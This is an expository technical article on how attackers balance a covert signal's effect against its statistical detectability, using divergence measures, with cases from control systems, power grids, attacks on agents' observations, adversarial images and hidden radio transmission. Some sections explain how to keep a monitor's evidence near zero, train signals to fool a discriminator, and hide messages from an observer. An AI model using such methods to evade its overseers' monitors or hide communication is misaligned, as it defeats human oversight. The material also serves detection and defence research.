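# Covert adversarial signals: trading effect on a target against statistical detectability

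## How an attacker weighs effect against the risk of detection

A covert adversarial signal is a disturbance that an attacker feeds into a system, chosen both for its effect on the system and for how little it changes what the defender observes. Researchers study such signals in hidden radio transmission, industrial control, power grids and machine learning. They mostly write the attacker's choice as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker maximises an effect, such as the error in the defender's estimates or the reward that a victim loses, while keeping detectability low. They usually measure detectability as a statistical divergence between the defender's observations with and without the attack.

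The setting has an attacker, a target system and a monitor, which is the procedure the defender uses to decide from observations whether an attack is under way. Models differ in whether the monitor reads the system's inputs, internal state or outputs. In *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017), the attacker replaces the commands that a controller sends to a machine, and the monitor receives only sensor measurements of what the machine then does. In *Stealth Attacks on the Smart Grid* (Sun, Esnaola and colleagues, 2018), the attacker adds random numbers to a power grid's measurements, and the operator tests the altered measurements. In *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022), the target is a software agent trained to earn reward in an environment. The attacker rewrites the agent's observations, and the agent can test its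 own record of observations and actions but cannot observe the environment's true state.

"Close to baseline" therefore always means close at some observation point. An attack can leave the outputs looking ordinary while the system's internal state reaches values it would never otherwise take. If the same noisy process turns inputs into outputs with and without the attack, the divergence at the output cannot exceed the divergence at the input (the data-processing inequality), so a downstream monitor never receives more evidence of the attack than an upstream one, and may receive less.

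### Detection as a choice between two hypotheses

The baseline distribution P gives the probabilities of what the monitor observes when there is no attack, and the attacked distribution Q gives them when the attacker's signal is present. The monitor must decide whether an observation x came from P or Q. It raises an alarm with probability α when there is no attack (the false-alarm rate) and misses an attack with probability β when there is one. Neither rate means much alone, because a detector that always declares an attack misses nothing, as Bai and colleagues note, but has a false-alarm rate of 1.

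The likelihood ratio Q(x)/P(x) divides the likelihood of an observation x under attack by its likelihood under normal operation. A likelihood-ratio test raises an alarm when this ratio reaches a threshold τ. Neyman and Pearson (1933) proved in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* that no other test with the same or a lower false-alarm rate detects more attacks.

The proof in Tulsiani's *Information and Coding Theory* (2025) takes a few lines. Let T(x) equal 1 where the likelihood-ratio test raises an alarm and 0 elsewhere, and let T′(x) do the same for any rival test. The product (T(x) − T′(x)) · (Q(x) − τP(x)) is never negative, because T is already 1 wherever the right-hand factor is positive and already 0 wherever it is negative. Adding up over all x gives

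(detection rate of T − detection rate of T′) ≥ τ · (false-alarm rate of T − false-alarm rate of T′).

If the rival raises no more false alarms than T, the right side is zero or more, so T detects at least as many attacks as the rival.

Suppose the monitor reads a single value, A or B, and the probability of A is 1/3 normally and 2/3 under attack. The likelihood ratio is 2 at A and 1/2 at B, so the test raises an alarm at A. It has a false-alarm rate of 1/3 and misses a third of attacks. A defender who can tolerate a false-alarm rate of only 1/10 has to randomise, raising an alarm at A with probability 3/10, and then catches one attack in five. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, include this randomisation at the threshold in their statement of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, because some false-alarm rates cannot be achieved exactly without it.

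### Total variation distance and the best monitor

The total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events S of [Q(S) − P(S)] = ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|.

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same observation. Its link to detection is direct. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever x falls in a set S, then α = P(S) and β = 1 − Q(S), so

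α + β = 1 − [Q(S) − P(S)] ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q).

The two sides are equal when S is the set of observations where Q(x) is at least P(x). This choice of S is the likelihood-ratio test with threshold 1. If attack and no attack are equally likely beforehand, the chance of error is ½(α + β), and the best monitor is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. In the example, TV is ½(1/3 + 1/3) = 1/3, so the best monitor is right two times in three.

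When TV = 0, the formula gives one half, the success rate of a coin toss. Bai and colleagues call such an attack strictly stealthy, which they define as one for which no detector has a detection rate higher than its false-alarm rate.

Assuming equal odds of attack and normal operation is a convention, and it favours the defender when attacks are rare. If only one reading in ten comes from an attack, an A in the example raises the odds of attack from 1 to 9 to 2 to 9, so normal operation is still more likely. The rule with the fewest errors then never raises an alarm. A defender who fears a missed attack more than a false alarm would reject that rule, which is a reason to cap the rate of one type of error and minimise the other, as Neyman and Pearson did, instead of counting all errors alike.

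### Kullback–Leibler divergence and long records

Total variation is awkward to use with many observations because it follows no simple rule as they accumulate. With several independent readings in the example, the likelihood ratio exceeds 1 exactly when A outnumbers B, so the best monitor takes a majority vote. It is right 67% of the time with one reading, 74% with three and 86% with nine. The corresponding total variation distances are 0.33, 0.48 and 0.71.

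The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does follow one. It is the average log-likelihood ratio between two distributions, taken under the one that comes first:

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log [Q(x)/P(x)].

For independent observations, the likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add, and so do the averages of those logarithms. The divergence for n readings is therefore n times the divergence for one. In the example, each reading contributes (2/3) log 2 − (1/3) log 2, which is a third of a bit, or about 0.23 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so nine readings contribute three bits.

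KL divergence is also asymmetric and unbounded, and both properties matter to an attacker. Imagine an attack that leaves a sensor alone except that, once in a thousand readings on average, it produces a value that never occurs in normal operation. The total variation distance is 0.001. D(Q‖P) is infinite, because a single such value proves the attack. D(P‖Q) is about 0.001 nats, because an ordinary reading is only very slight evidence that all is well. (The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, stays finite here.)

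The direction of the divergence that matters to an attacker depends on which error rate the monitor caps. Suppose the monitor has a long record of n independent observations, with baseline distribution P and attacked distribution Q. *A doubly composite Chernoff-Stein lemma and its applications* (Lami, 2025) states the Chernoff–Stein lemma for a monitor that keeps its false-alarm rate below a fixed cap, in which case the smallest achievable probability of missing the attack shrinks roughly as e^(−n·D(P‖Q)). If the monitor instead caps its rate of missed attacks, swapping the distributions in the lemma shows that the smallest achievable false-alarm rate shrinks roughly as e^(−n·D(Q‖P)).

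With the faulty sensor, a monitor that responds only to the impossible value never raises a false alarm, which fits an infinite D(Q‖P). It misses the attack with probability 0.999^n, or about e^(−0.001n), which fits a D(P‖Q) of about 0.001.

The two directions of the divergence are easy to confuse. Sun and colleagues justify penalising D(attacked‖baseline) by tying it to the rate at which the probability of missing an attack falls, but in Lami's statement that rate is D(baseline‖attacked). Their penalty instead measures how fast false alarms can fall for a monitor that must catch most attacks. Bai and colleagues use it in that sense when they call an attack ε-stealthy if no detector that keeps its missed attacks below a cap can make its false-alarm rate fall faster than e^(−εk) over k time steps.

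The lemma assumes that the defender knows P and Q exactly. Lami also reviews results for a defender who knows only a set of possible distributions for each hypothesis. When both sets are closed and convex, the exponent is the smallest KL divergence between a member of the baseline set and a member of the attacked set. This holds even if an adversary can pick a different member at every step.

A more practical worry is that the lemma describes a limit. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) makes the point that asymptotic results of this kind offer no concrete guarantee for a finite number of samples, and a real monitor has to decide after a finite number. Pinsker's inequality fills much of the gap:

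TV(P, Q) ≤ √(D/2), with D in nats.

D can be the KL divergence in either direction, since total variation is symmetric. If an attacker keeps the divergence of the whole record to 0.02 nats, total variation is at most 0.1, and even the best monitor succeeds at most 55% of the time at equal odds. Above 2 nats, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative. Nine readings in the example carry 2.08 nats. For such divergences, Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber bound, √(1 − e^(−D)), which always stays below 1. It gives 0.94 for the nine readings, where the true distance is 0.71.

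### Penalty or budget

Let E(a) be the effect of an attack a, and D(a) the divergence that it causes at the monitor. The attacker's problem then comes in a penalised form,

maximise E(a) − λ·D(a),

where the penalty weight λ sets how much effect the attacker gives up to reduce divergence by one unit, and in a constrained form,

maximise E(a) subject to D(a) ≤ ε,

where ε is the detectability budget. The models introduced above divide between these forms, and they measure divergence differently as well.

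| Model | Effect the attacker seeks | Treatment of detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Less information about the grid's state in the operator's measurements | Penalty: λ · D(attacked‖baseline), λ ≥ 1 |
| Bai and colleagues | Larger error in the controller's estimate | Budget: D(attacked‖baseline) per time step ≤ ε |
| Franzmeyer and colleagues | Lower reward for the agent | Budget: D(baseline‖attacked) over the whole trajectory ≤ ε |

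Every solution of the penalised problem also solves a constrained one. If an attack a* maximises E − λD, it also has the greatest effect E of any attack within a detectability budget of D(a*). Any attack a within that budget satisfies E(a) ≤ E(a*) − λ·[D(a*) − D(a)], and neither λ nor the bracket is negative, so a has no more effect than a*.

The converse holds when the frontier, the curve of the greatest effect available at each level of divergence, is concave, so that each extra unit of divergence adds less effect than the one before. For any budget above zero, a straight line then touches the curve at that budget and lies above it elsewhere, and its slope is the matching λ.

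For example, an attacker might bias a fair coin by raising the probability of heads by a small δ, where each unit of δ is worth g to the attacker. Canonne calculates that the KL divergence from the fair coin is about 2δ². If the attacker subtracts a penalty of λ times the divergence, maximising gδ − 2λδ² gives δ = g/(4λ). If the divergence is instead capped at a budget of ε, the best choice is δ = √(ε/2). The two values of δ are equal when λ = g/√(8ε). Halving λ doubles the bias and quadruples the divergence. As ε approaches zero, the matching λ grows without limit, so no finite penalty makes this attacker strictly stealthy.

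If the frontier is not concave, some budgets have optimal attacks that are not optimal under any penalty weight. Suppose the attacker has three options: do nothing, launch a medium attack with effect 1 and divergence 1, or launch a large attack with effect 4 and divergence 2. With a budget of 1, the medium attack is best. Under a penalty, it beats doing nothing only if λ ≤ 1 and beats the large attack only if λ ≥ 3, so it is never the best option. Randomising removes this mismatch between the budget and penalty forms. An attacker who tosses a private coin before each run, launching the large attack on heads and doing nothing on tails, has an average effect of 2. Because KL divergence is convex, the mixture's divergence is at most 1. When the effect is an average over runs and the attacker may randomise freely, the frontier is always concave and the two forms agree for every positive budget.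 However, if the frontier has a straight stretch, all the points along it tie for the same λ, so the penalty weight alone does not determine how much divergence the attacker will accept.

Sun and colleagues restrict the attacker to Gaussian noise, so the argument from randomising does not carry over directly. They prove instead that their objective is convex when λ is at least 1, where changing λ moves the attacker along the frontier. Below 1 it is not convex, and they leave that case open. Franzmeyer and colleagues start from a budget and solve it through a penalty. Their algorithm improves the attack for the current λ, then raises λ if the divergence exceeds ε and lowers it if there is room to spare. (The objective as printed subtracts the penalty from a reward that the attacker is minimising. It should add it.)

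A divergence budget is easier to interpret than a penalty weight λ, because Pinsker's inequality converts the budget into an upper limit on the monitor's accuracy. A value of λ gives no such limit until someone solves the problem and measures the divergence. But the same budget ε can permit very different levels of detectability, depending on whether it covers a whole trajectory or each time step. A budget of 0.01 nats over a whole trajectory, as in Franzmeyer and colleagues, keeps the best monitor's accuracy below 54% when an attack is as likely as not. A budget of 0.01 nats per time step, as in Bai and colleagues, adds up to 10 nats over a thousand steps. If the attack uses that budget to add a constant shift to independent Gaussian readings, the best monitor is right about 99% of the time.

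### Small changes to a signal and small changes to a distribution

Much of the literature on adversarial attacks instead limits the attacker with a norm bound. The attacker may add a disturbance φ to each input as long as its length ‖φ‖ stays below some limit B. This restricts how far any single input moves, whereas a divergence bound restricts how much the probabilities of the observations change, and neither restriction implies the other.

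Suppose an attack adds 0.01 to every reading of a sensor that has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The KL divergence per reading is 0.01²/(2σ²). If σ is 1, that is 0.00005 nats, and a single reading gives almost no evidence of the attack. If σ is 0.001, the divergence is 50 nats and a single reading is nearly conclusive, even though the norm of the disturbance is the same.

Franzmeyer and colleagues construct the opposite case, an attack that falsifies most observations but leaves their distribution unchanged. An environment starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3. The agent observes the state and picks an action. An attacker who always reports the wrong state cuts the agent's expected reward from 1 to 0, but the reports then follow (2/3, 1/3) where the agent expects (1/3, 2/3), as in the example above. To hide the attack better, the attacker can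 always lie when the true state is 1 and lie half the time when it is 2. The agent now receives "state 1" only when a true state 2 is misreported, with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, just as in normal operation. Two in three reports are false, each as wrong as a report can be, but the divergence is zero. This concealment weakens the attack modestly, raising the agent's expected reward from 0 to 1/6.

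These bounds also call for different defences. Franzmeyer and colleagues argue that a defender can counter disturbances of small norm by making the agent's decisions less sensitive to its inputs, and attacks of large divergence by detecting them and switching to a fallback. An attack with a large norm and a small divergence evades both defences, but only at the observation point the attacker planned for. Suppose a monitor in the two-state example could read the true state alongside the report. The two always agree in normal operation, but agree only one time in three under the attack. The total variation distance between the joint distributions is 2/3, so the best monitor, which could only guess when it saw the report alone, would be right five times in six.

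## Jensen–Shannon divergence and related measures as detection tests

Lin (1991), in *Divergence measures based on the Shannon entropy*, introduced a family of measures that, unlike KL divergence, stay finite when an attack produces a value that never occurs in normal operation. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) belongs to this family. JSD compares the baseline distribution P and the attacked distribution Q with their equal mixture, M = ½(P + Q), instead of with each other:

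JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M).

M(x) is at least P(x)/2 and at least Q(x)/2, so neither likelihood ratio in this formula exceeds 2, and JSD never exceeds 1 bit. JSD values below are in bits unless labeled as nats.

### What one observation tells the monitor

Suppose a fair coin Z determines whether an observation X comes from an attack. On heads X follows Q, and on tails it follows P, so X follows M overall. The mutual information between X and Z is the average logarithm of the probability of X given Z, divided by its overall probability. Writing out the two sides of the coin gives

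I(X; Z) = ½ Σ P(x) log [P(x)/M(x)] + ½ Σ Q(x) log [Q(x)/M(x)] = JSD(P, Q).

*Connecting Jensen-Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (Dorent, Golland and Wells, 2025) uses the same argument to analyse classifiers. Mutual information also equals the uncertainty that an observation removes. The coin Z starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, and an average of H(Z|X) remains after the monitor sees X, so JSD = 1 − H(Z|X).

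This form leads to bounds on r, the best monitor's probability of error at equal odds. After seeing x, the monitor assigns probability a = Q(x)/[P(x) + Q(x)] to an attack. The best monitor chooses the more likely explanation and is wrong with probability min(a, 1 − a). Its remaining uncertainty is the binary entropy h(a) = −a log a − (1 − a) log(1 − a). Averaged over all observations, min(a, 1 − a) equals r and h(a) equals 1 − JSD.

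The binary entropy is a concave curve that rises from 0 at a = 0 to 1 at a = ½ and falls back to 0 at a = 1. It therefore lies on or above the straight lines between those points, which means that min(a, 1 − a) ≤ ½h(a). Averaging both sides gives

r ≤ (1 − JSD)/2.

Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, proved the bound this way, with H(Z|X) in place of 1 − JSD. A bound in the other direction also follows from concavity. Since h(a) = h(1 − a), the remaining uncertainty is the average of h over the monitor's error probabilities, and the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average. Hence

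h(r) ≥ 1 − JSD.

In the example from the previous section, a reading is A or B, with probabilities (1/3, 2/3) normally and (2/3, 1/3) under attack. The mixture is (1/2, 1/2), and JSD is 1 − h(1/3), which is about 0.082 bits or 0.057 nats. The first bound limits the best monitor's error rate to 46%. The second gives h(r) ≥ h(1/3), so r is at least 1/3, which is exactly the true error.

| JSD (bits) | Accuracy of the best monitor at equal odds |
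|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.5% to 55.9% |
| 0.1 | 55% to 68.4% |
| 0.5 | 75% to 89.0% |
| 0.9 | 95% to 98.7% |

Accuracy is at the top of these ranges when every observation is equally strong evidence, as in the example, and at the bottom when each observation either shows for certain whether there is an attack or is uninformative. An attacker who wants to guarantee concealment therefore has to rely on the upper figure, and a defender who wants to guarantee detection has to rely on the lower one.

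Lin also gave a lower bound on the error that does not require inverting h. *Hierarchical Multiclass Decompositions with Application to Authorship Determination* (2010) restates it as r ≥ (1 − JSD)²/4. This bound is weaker and gives only 0.21 in the example.

### How JSD differs from KL divergence

JSD is symmetric in P and Q, which suits a monitor for which missed attacks and false alarms are equally serious. If the monitor instead caps its false-alarm rate, the relevant quantity over a long record is D(P‖Q), which an attacker who minimises JSD may not be minimising.

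Because JSD is at most 1 bit, an attacker who maximises E − λ·JSD never incurs a penalty greater than λ. If an attack adds more than λ to the effect, the attacker prefers it to doing nothing, even when the monitor is certain to detect it. A JSD penalty therefore describes an attacker who can tolerate being caught. With a penalty on D(Q‖P), no finite effect can justify an attack that ever produces a value that is impossible under P, because the penalty is then infinite.

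The faulty sensor from the previous section produces an impossible value once in a thousand readings on average. Its D(Q‖P) is infinite, but its JSD is only 0.0005 bits, because a single reading rarely reveals anything. An attacker with a JSD this small is still very likely to be detected over many readings. After 10,000 readings, the chance that no impossible value has appeared is less than 1 in 20,000.

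Dorent and colleagues derived the smallest KL divergence compatible with a given JSD. Their formula implies that JSD in nats is at most about 0.35 times the KL divergence in either direction. A cap on KL therefore also caps JSD, but the converse is false, as the faulty sensor shows.

KL divergence adds up over independent readings, but JSD levels off because it measures information about a single coin flip, which is at most one bit. In the two-value example, nine readings have nine times the KL divergence of one but only about six times the JSD, which rises from 0.08 to 0.51 bits. An attacker can still use the JSD of a single reading to plan a long attack, because the JSD of n independent readings is at most n times that of one. To be right 99% of the time, a monitor needs a record with a JSD of at least 1 − h(0.01), or 0.92 bits, which takes at least 12 readings in the example.

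*Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper bound on the number of readings a defender needs. If d is the JSD of one reading in bits, a likelihood-ratio test with threshold 1 has an error of at most ε after ln(1/ε)/(d ln 2) independent readings. The proof starts from a standard result that the error after n readings falls at least as fast as e^(−nC), where C is the Chernoff information, and then shows that C is at least as large as the JSD in nats. For an error of 1% in the example, the formula gives 82 readings, while the exact number needed is 47.

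Richter and colleagues also studied a monitor that decides on each reading separately, then takes a majority vote. Their guarantee for it requires 2 ln(1/ε)/d² readings, which is far more when d is small. In the two-value example voting loses nothing, because each reading carries equally strong evidence. But suppose one reading in a hundred proves which hypothesis is true, and the other 99 look the same either way. JSD is then 0.01 bits per reading. A likelihood-ratio test reaches a 1% error after about 390 readings, because one decisive reading is enough. A majority vote with random guesses on the uninformative readings needs about 54,000. A defender who collects only yes-or-no alarms from separate sensors may likewise need many more readings.

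These calculations assume that readings are independent. If a sensor normally produces independent fair coin tosses and an attack makes it repeat the first toss, each reading on its own has the same distribution as before, so its JSD is zero. But the JSD over a record of 20 readings is nearly 1 bit. Both sides therefore have to calculate the divergence over all the data the monitor can store.

The square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence obeys the triangle inequality, but KL divergence does not. This is useful to a defender whose recorded baseline is out of date. If ordinary wear has moved the system by at most 0.1 on the square-root scale, and current readings differ from the recorded baseline by 0.3, wear alone cannot explain the difference.

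### Where the measures agree

For small changes, the choice between these divergences hardly matters. KL divergence, JSD and total variation distance are all f-divergences, meaning that each has the form Σ P(x) f(Q(x)/P(x)) for some convex function f with f(1) = 0. Another member of the class is the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(Q‖P) = Σ [Q(x) − P(x)]²/P(x).

Write Q(x) = P(x)(1 + u(x)), where u is the relative change in the probability of x. The average of u under P is zero, because both distributions sum to 1, and the average of u² is χ². Expanding f around 1, the constant term is zero and the linear term averages to zero, so the first term that remains is ½f″(1)·χ². *On f-Divergences* (2018) gives this rule for the class in general. For KL divergence f(t) = t ln t and f″(1) = 1. For JSD f″(1) = ¼. In nats, then,

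KL ≈ χ²/2 and JSD ≈ χ²/8.

For a fair coin whose probability of heads rises by δ, χ² is 4δ², KL is about 2δ², as Canonne found, and JSD is about δ²/2. An attacker who penalises KL with weight λ therefore chooses almost the same δ as one who penalises JSD with weight 4λ. Total variation for the coin is δ rather than a multiple of δ², because its f has a corner at 1 and so has no second derivative there. If the effect on the target is also proportional to δ, an attacker who penalises total variation either does nothing or makes the largest change available.

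The approximation is fairly good even for the two-value example, where the likelihood ratios are 2 and ½. χ² is 0.5 in that example, so the approximation gives a KL of 0.25 nats and a JSD of 0.0625 nats. The true values are 0.231 and 0.057 nats.

The rule that KL is about χ²/2 and JSD about χ²/8 fails when the attack makes some rare value much more common. According to *f-divergence Inequalities* (2015), the ratio of KL to χ² tends to ½ if the largest likelihood ratio tends to 1, and a small total variation distance does not ensure this. Suppose a sensor value has a probability of one in a million normally and one in a thousand under attack. The total variation distance is only about 0.001, but the likelihood ratio at that value is 1,000. Since χ² is about 1, the rule predicts a KL of about 0.5 nats and a JSD of about 0.125, but the true values are about 0.006 and 0.0003. An attacker who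 used χ² as the penalty would avoid this attack, while one who used JSD would see almost no penalty for it.

*Divergence Inequalities with Applications in Ergodic Theory* (2024) shows that if all likelihood ratios stay within a fixed range, an f-divergence lies between two multiples of χ². These multiples depend on the second derivative of f over that range. For example, if the likelihood ratios are between ½ and 2, KL divergence lies between χ²/4 and χ².

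### Estimating a divergence from samples

Even when the monitor knows both distributions, JSD can be hard to calculate because it involves a mixture. Ding and Ashok (2021), in *Bounds on mutual information of mixture data for classification tasks*, note that the mutual information between mixture data and its class label has no analytical expression. The KL divergence between two Gaussian distributions does have one, which makes KL convenient in models with Gaussian noise.

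A defender often has only recorded observations from which to estimate the JSD. The simplest estimate, called the plug-in estimate, puts the observed frequency of each value into the formula. It is biased upwards because two samples from the same distribution rarely have exactly the same frequencies. With k possible values and n observations in each sample, the small-change rule gives an average plug-in JSD of about (k − 1)/(4n) nats when there is no attack. For 100 values and 1,000 observations per sample, this is 0.036 bits, nearly half the true JSD in the two-value example.

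The problem grows quickly when each observation has many measurements. If a defender divides each of nine measurements into ten bins, there are a billion possible combinations. Two sets of 100,000 observations, spread evenly over these combinations, would share almost none of them, and the plug-in JSD would be close to 1 bit with or without an attack. Wilkinson and Lester (2024), in *Statistical divergences in high-dimensional hypothesis testing*, warn that the usual remedy, discarding some measurements, can make a test much less sensitive.

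Bias in the estimate need not cause false alarms if the defender sets the threshold from the data. In a permutation test, the defender pools the two samples, reassigns the labels at random many times and recalculates the estimate each time. The defender raises an alarm if the original estimate exceeds, say, 95% of the recalculated ones. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (Ribero, Schrab and Gretton, 2026) uses this method to hold the false-alarm rate at the chosen level for any sample size, provided the observations are independent. The method controls only false alarms, so a test based on a poor estimate may still miss most attacks.

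A trained classifier offers another way to estimate JSD. The defender trains it on labelled examples to output c(x), the probability that x came from an attack. Its log-loss L is the average of −log c(x) over attacked observations and −log(1 − c(x)) over normal ones, with the two kinds weighted equally. Dorent and colleagues derive the exact relation, which in bits is

JSD = 1 − L + δ,

where δ is the average KL divergence between the true probabilities of attack and the classifier's. Since δ is never negative, 1 − L is a lower bound on JSD.

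In the two-value example, a classifier that outputs 2/3 at A and 1/3 at B has a log-loss of 0.918 bits, and the bound equals the true JSD of 0.082. An overconfident classifier that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 makes the same optimal decisions, but its log-loss is 1.21 bits and its bound is below zero. A poor bound can therefore come from badly calibrated probabilities as well as from a failure to separate the classes.

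The defender has to measure the classifier's loss on examples held out from training. Wilkinson and Lester explain that a classifier that has memorised its training data can otherwise appear to separate two identical distributions. In a simple test, they trained a small neural network on 1,000 samples from each of two Gaussian distributions and measured its loss on another 1,000 from each. The resulting estimates settled close to the true JSD for a range of distances between the two means.

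The same relation underlies generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce imitation data while a classifier, the discriminator, learns to tell it from real data. Dorent and colleagues trace the link to the 2014 paper that introduced these networks. With a perfect discriminator, the generator in effect minimises the JSD between real and imitation data. An attacker can train a covert signal in the same way, without a formula for either distribution, by rewarding it for its effect on the target and for confusing a discriminator. But the discriminator gives only a lower bound on the JSD. A defender can therefore treat a high value as evidence of a difference, within sampling error, but an attacker who reaches a low value has shown only that this discriminator fails to detect the signal.

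KL divergence is harder to estimate reliably than JSD. Dorent and colleagues cite a theoretical result that widely used lower-bound estimators cannot exceed log n with n samples, so these estimators need at least 22,000 samples to produce an estimate of 10 nats. In one of their tests, where the true KL divergence was 10 nats, a direct estimator called MINE overestimated it by 1.6 nats on average, with a variance of 12. A bound calculated from JSD was 2.6 nats too low, with a variance of 0.7.

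### Maximum mean discrepancy and Wasserstein distance

Two other measures avoid likelihood ratios altogether. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares observations through a kernel k(x, y), a function that scores how similar two observations are. With X and X′ drawn independently from the baseline distribution, and Y and Y′ from the attacked one,

MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y).

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is large when observations from the same distribution resemble each other more than they resemble observations from the other distribution. A defender can estimate it without bias by averaging over pairs of samples, without modelling either distribution. The Gaussian kernel is a common choice for scoring similarity. Its score falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between two observations grows, at a rate set by a bandwidth parameter. With this kernel, MMD is zero only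 when the distributions are identical. MMD is also at most twice the total variation distance, so a large value proves that a good monitor exists, but a small value does not rule one out.

Ribero and colleagues compared MMD with tests based on f-divergences and found that no test was best everywhere. MMD was the most powerful at detecting smooth ripples in a uniform distribution. It did poorly when the change was a small, narrow bump on an exponentially falling curve, a standard test problem from particle physics. A test based on a smoothed version of χ² beat MMD on that problem at every bump size. A test based on KL worked well for small bumps but stopped improving as they grew. A defender who does not know what an attack will look like can combine several tests. Their combined test came close to the best single test on the smooth ripples.

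The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other. If an attack adds 0.01 to every reading of a sensor, the Wasserstein distance is 0.01 regardless of the sensor's noise, while the KL divergence can be negligible or huge depending on that noise. The Wasserstein distance therefore measures the size of a change but is a poor guide to whether a monitor can detect it. Recording a voltage in millivolts instead of volts also multiplies the Wasserstein distance by 1,000 but leaves f-divergences such as KL unchanged.

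The Wasserstein distance has an advantage over JSD in optimisation. When two distributions do not overlap, JSD is 1 bit however far apart they are, so an attacker who starts from an obvious attack and improves it in small steps cannot tell from JSD which changes bring the distributions closer. The Wasserstein distance falls steadily as they approach each other.

### A theoretical limit and an alarm score

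The divergence between the true distributions P and Q limits how well any monitor can detect an attack from the same observations. A defender may also calculate a divergence from data, such as the JSD between a classifier's outputs for two versions of an image, and raise an alarm when it is high. An attack that keeps this score low may still be easy for another monitor to detect.

Wilkinson and Lester built a data set that illustrates the difference. Each of its 100,000 records contained three vectors, x, y and z, with three components each. The researchers reversed all three vectors in up to three quarters of the records in which the triple product, x·(y × z), was positive. This changed a relationship among the nine components, but each component still followed a standard normal distribution and every pair still looked independent. A defender who checked all the one- and two-dimensional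 histograms would therefore have found nothing unusual. A neural network trained for a couple of minutes gave a lower bound of 0.077 ± 0.003 nats on the KL divergence from independent normal data.

The network could not distinguish the data, which had a true maximum reversal rate of 0.75, from simulations with maximum rates of 0.625 or 0.875. These distributions differ, but the estimated lower bound on their divergence was consistent with zero.

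One estimator can also miss differences that another detects in every trial. Ribero and colleagues used several methods to try to make image classifiers forget ten training images, then compared the results with classifiers retrained without those images. They also tested two classifiers retrained with different settings. MMD detected a difference in every trial of all six comparisons, while the KL-based test detected none in four of them. The researchers suggest that the ten-dimensional data may have made the KL estimate hard to optimise, or that the log-likelihood ratio was numerically unstable.

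MMD has also produced misleading negatives. When earlier researchers used it with a fixed Gaussian kernel, it failed to distinguish images altered to fool a classifier from ordinary images. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) reproduced this failure on a standard set of small photographs in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*. They then replaced the kernel with one that compared features from the second-to-last layer of a trained classifier, and tuned it for detection. They tested it against six attacks, using sets of 500 images and changes of at most 8 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel. The new test had the highest detection rate of all the valid tests on every attack.

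Gao and colleagues also found that the usual permutation threshold fails when altered images depend on one another, for instance when an attacker makes several from the same photograph. In that case, an MMD test with a tuned Gaussian kernel exceeded its intended false-alarm rate of 5%. They restored the intended rate with a resampling method designed for dependent data.

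## Hidden radio transmission and the square-root law

Hidden communication is the oldest well-understood case of the trade-off between effect and detectability. A sender tries to get a message to a receiver while an observer, the defender in this case, tries to detect whether anyone is transmitting. The effect is the length of the message. Encryption does not prevent detection because it hides only the message's content.

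### Cachin's definition of a hidden message

*An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) defines security for steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one, such as a digital image. Cachin first presented the definition in 1998. In the usual illustration, two prisoners plan an escape through letters that a warden reads. Let P be the distribution of ordinary letters and Q the distribution of letters with hidden content. Cachin calls a system ε-secure if the divergence D(P‖Q) is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero.

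This direction of the KL divergence suits a warden who limits false alarms. Cachin proved that a warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner misses a hidden message with probability at least 2^(−ε), with ε in bits. For ε = 0.1, this probability is at least 93%.

The guarantee depends on the baseline distribution. A one-time pad combines a message with a secret random key of the same length, and the result looks exactly like random bits. This makes it perfectly secure if the prisoners normally exchange random bits, but Cachin remarks that no warden would allow that.

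Later researchers kept KL divergence as the measure of detectability. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) quotes Cachin's definition, and much of the theory of hidden radio transmission also sets an upper limit on KL divergence.

### Deriving the square-root law

In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) asked how much a radio sender can hide in background noise. An observer records n samples, each Gaussian noise with variance σ² when nobody transmits. The sender and receiver share a secret codebook that assigns each possible message a random signal, whose values are Gaussian with variance uσ². The observer knows how the sender generated the codebook but not what it contains, so a transmission looks like Gaussian noise with a slightly larger variance, (1 + u)σ².

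The divergence per sample is

D(attacked‖baseline) = ½[u − ln(1 + u)] ≈ u²/4 nats.

The reverse direction has the same leading term. Over n independent samples the divergence is about nu²/4, so a total budget of ε allows

u ≈ 2√(ε/n).

A receiver with the same noise as the observer can recover at most ½ ln(1 + u) nats per sample, by Shannon's formula for a Gaussian channel. For small u this is about u/2, and the whole message can therefore contain about

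n · u/2 = √(εn) nats.

If ε = 0.02, Pinsker's inequality limits the best observer's accuracy to at most 55% when transmission and silence are equally likely. With 10,000 samples, the signal can have 0.28% of the noise power and carry about 14 nats, or 20 bits. With 1,000,000 samples, a hundred times as many, the signal can have only 0.028% of the noise power, but it can carry a message ten times as long, about 141 nats.

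The square root arises because the message grows in proportion to u but the divergence grows with u². *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015) explains it more physically. The total energy of the noise over n samples averages nσ² but fluctuates by an amount proportional to σ²√n, and the sender's energy has to stay within that fluctuation. In both examples above, the signal adds a fifth of a standard deviation to the total energy.

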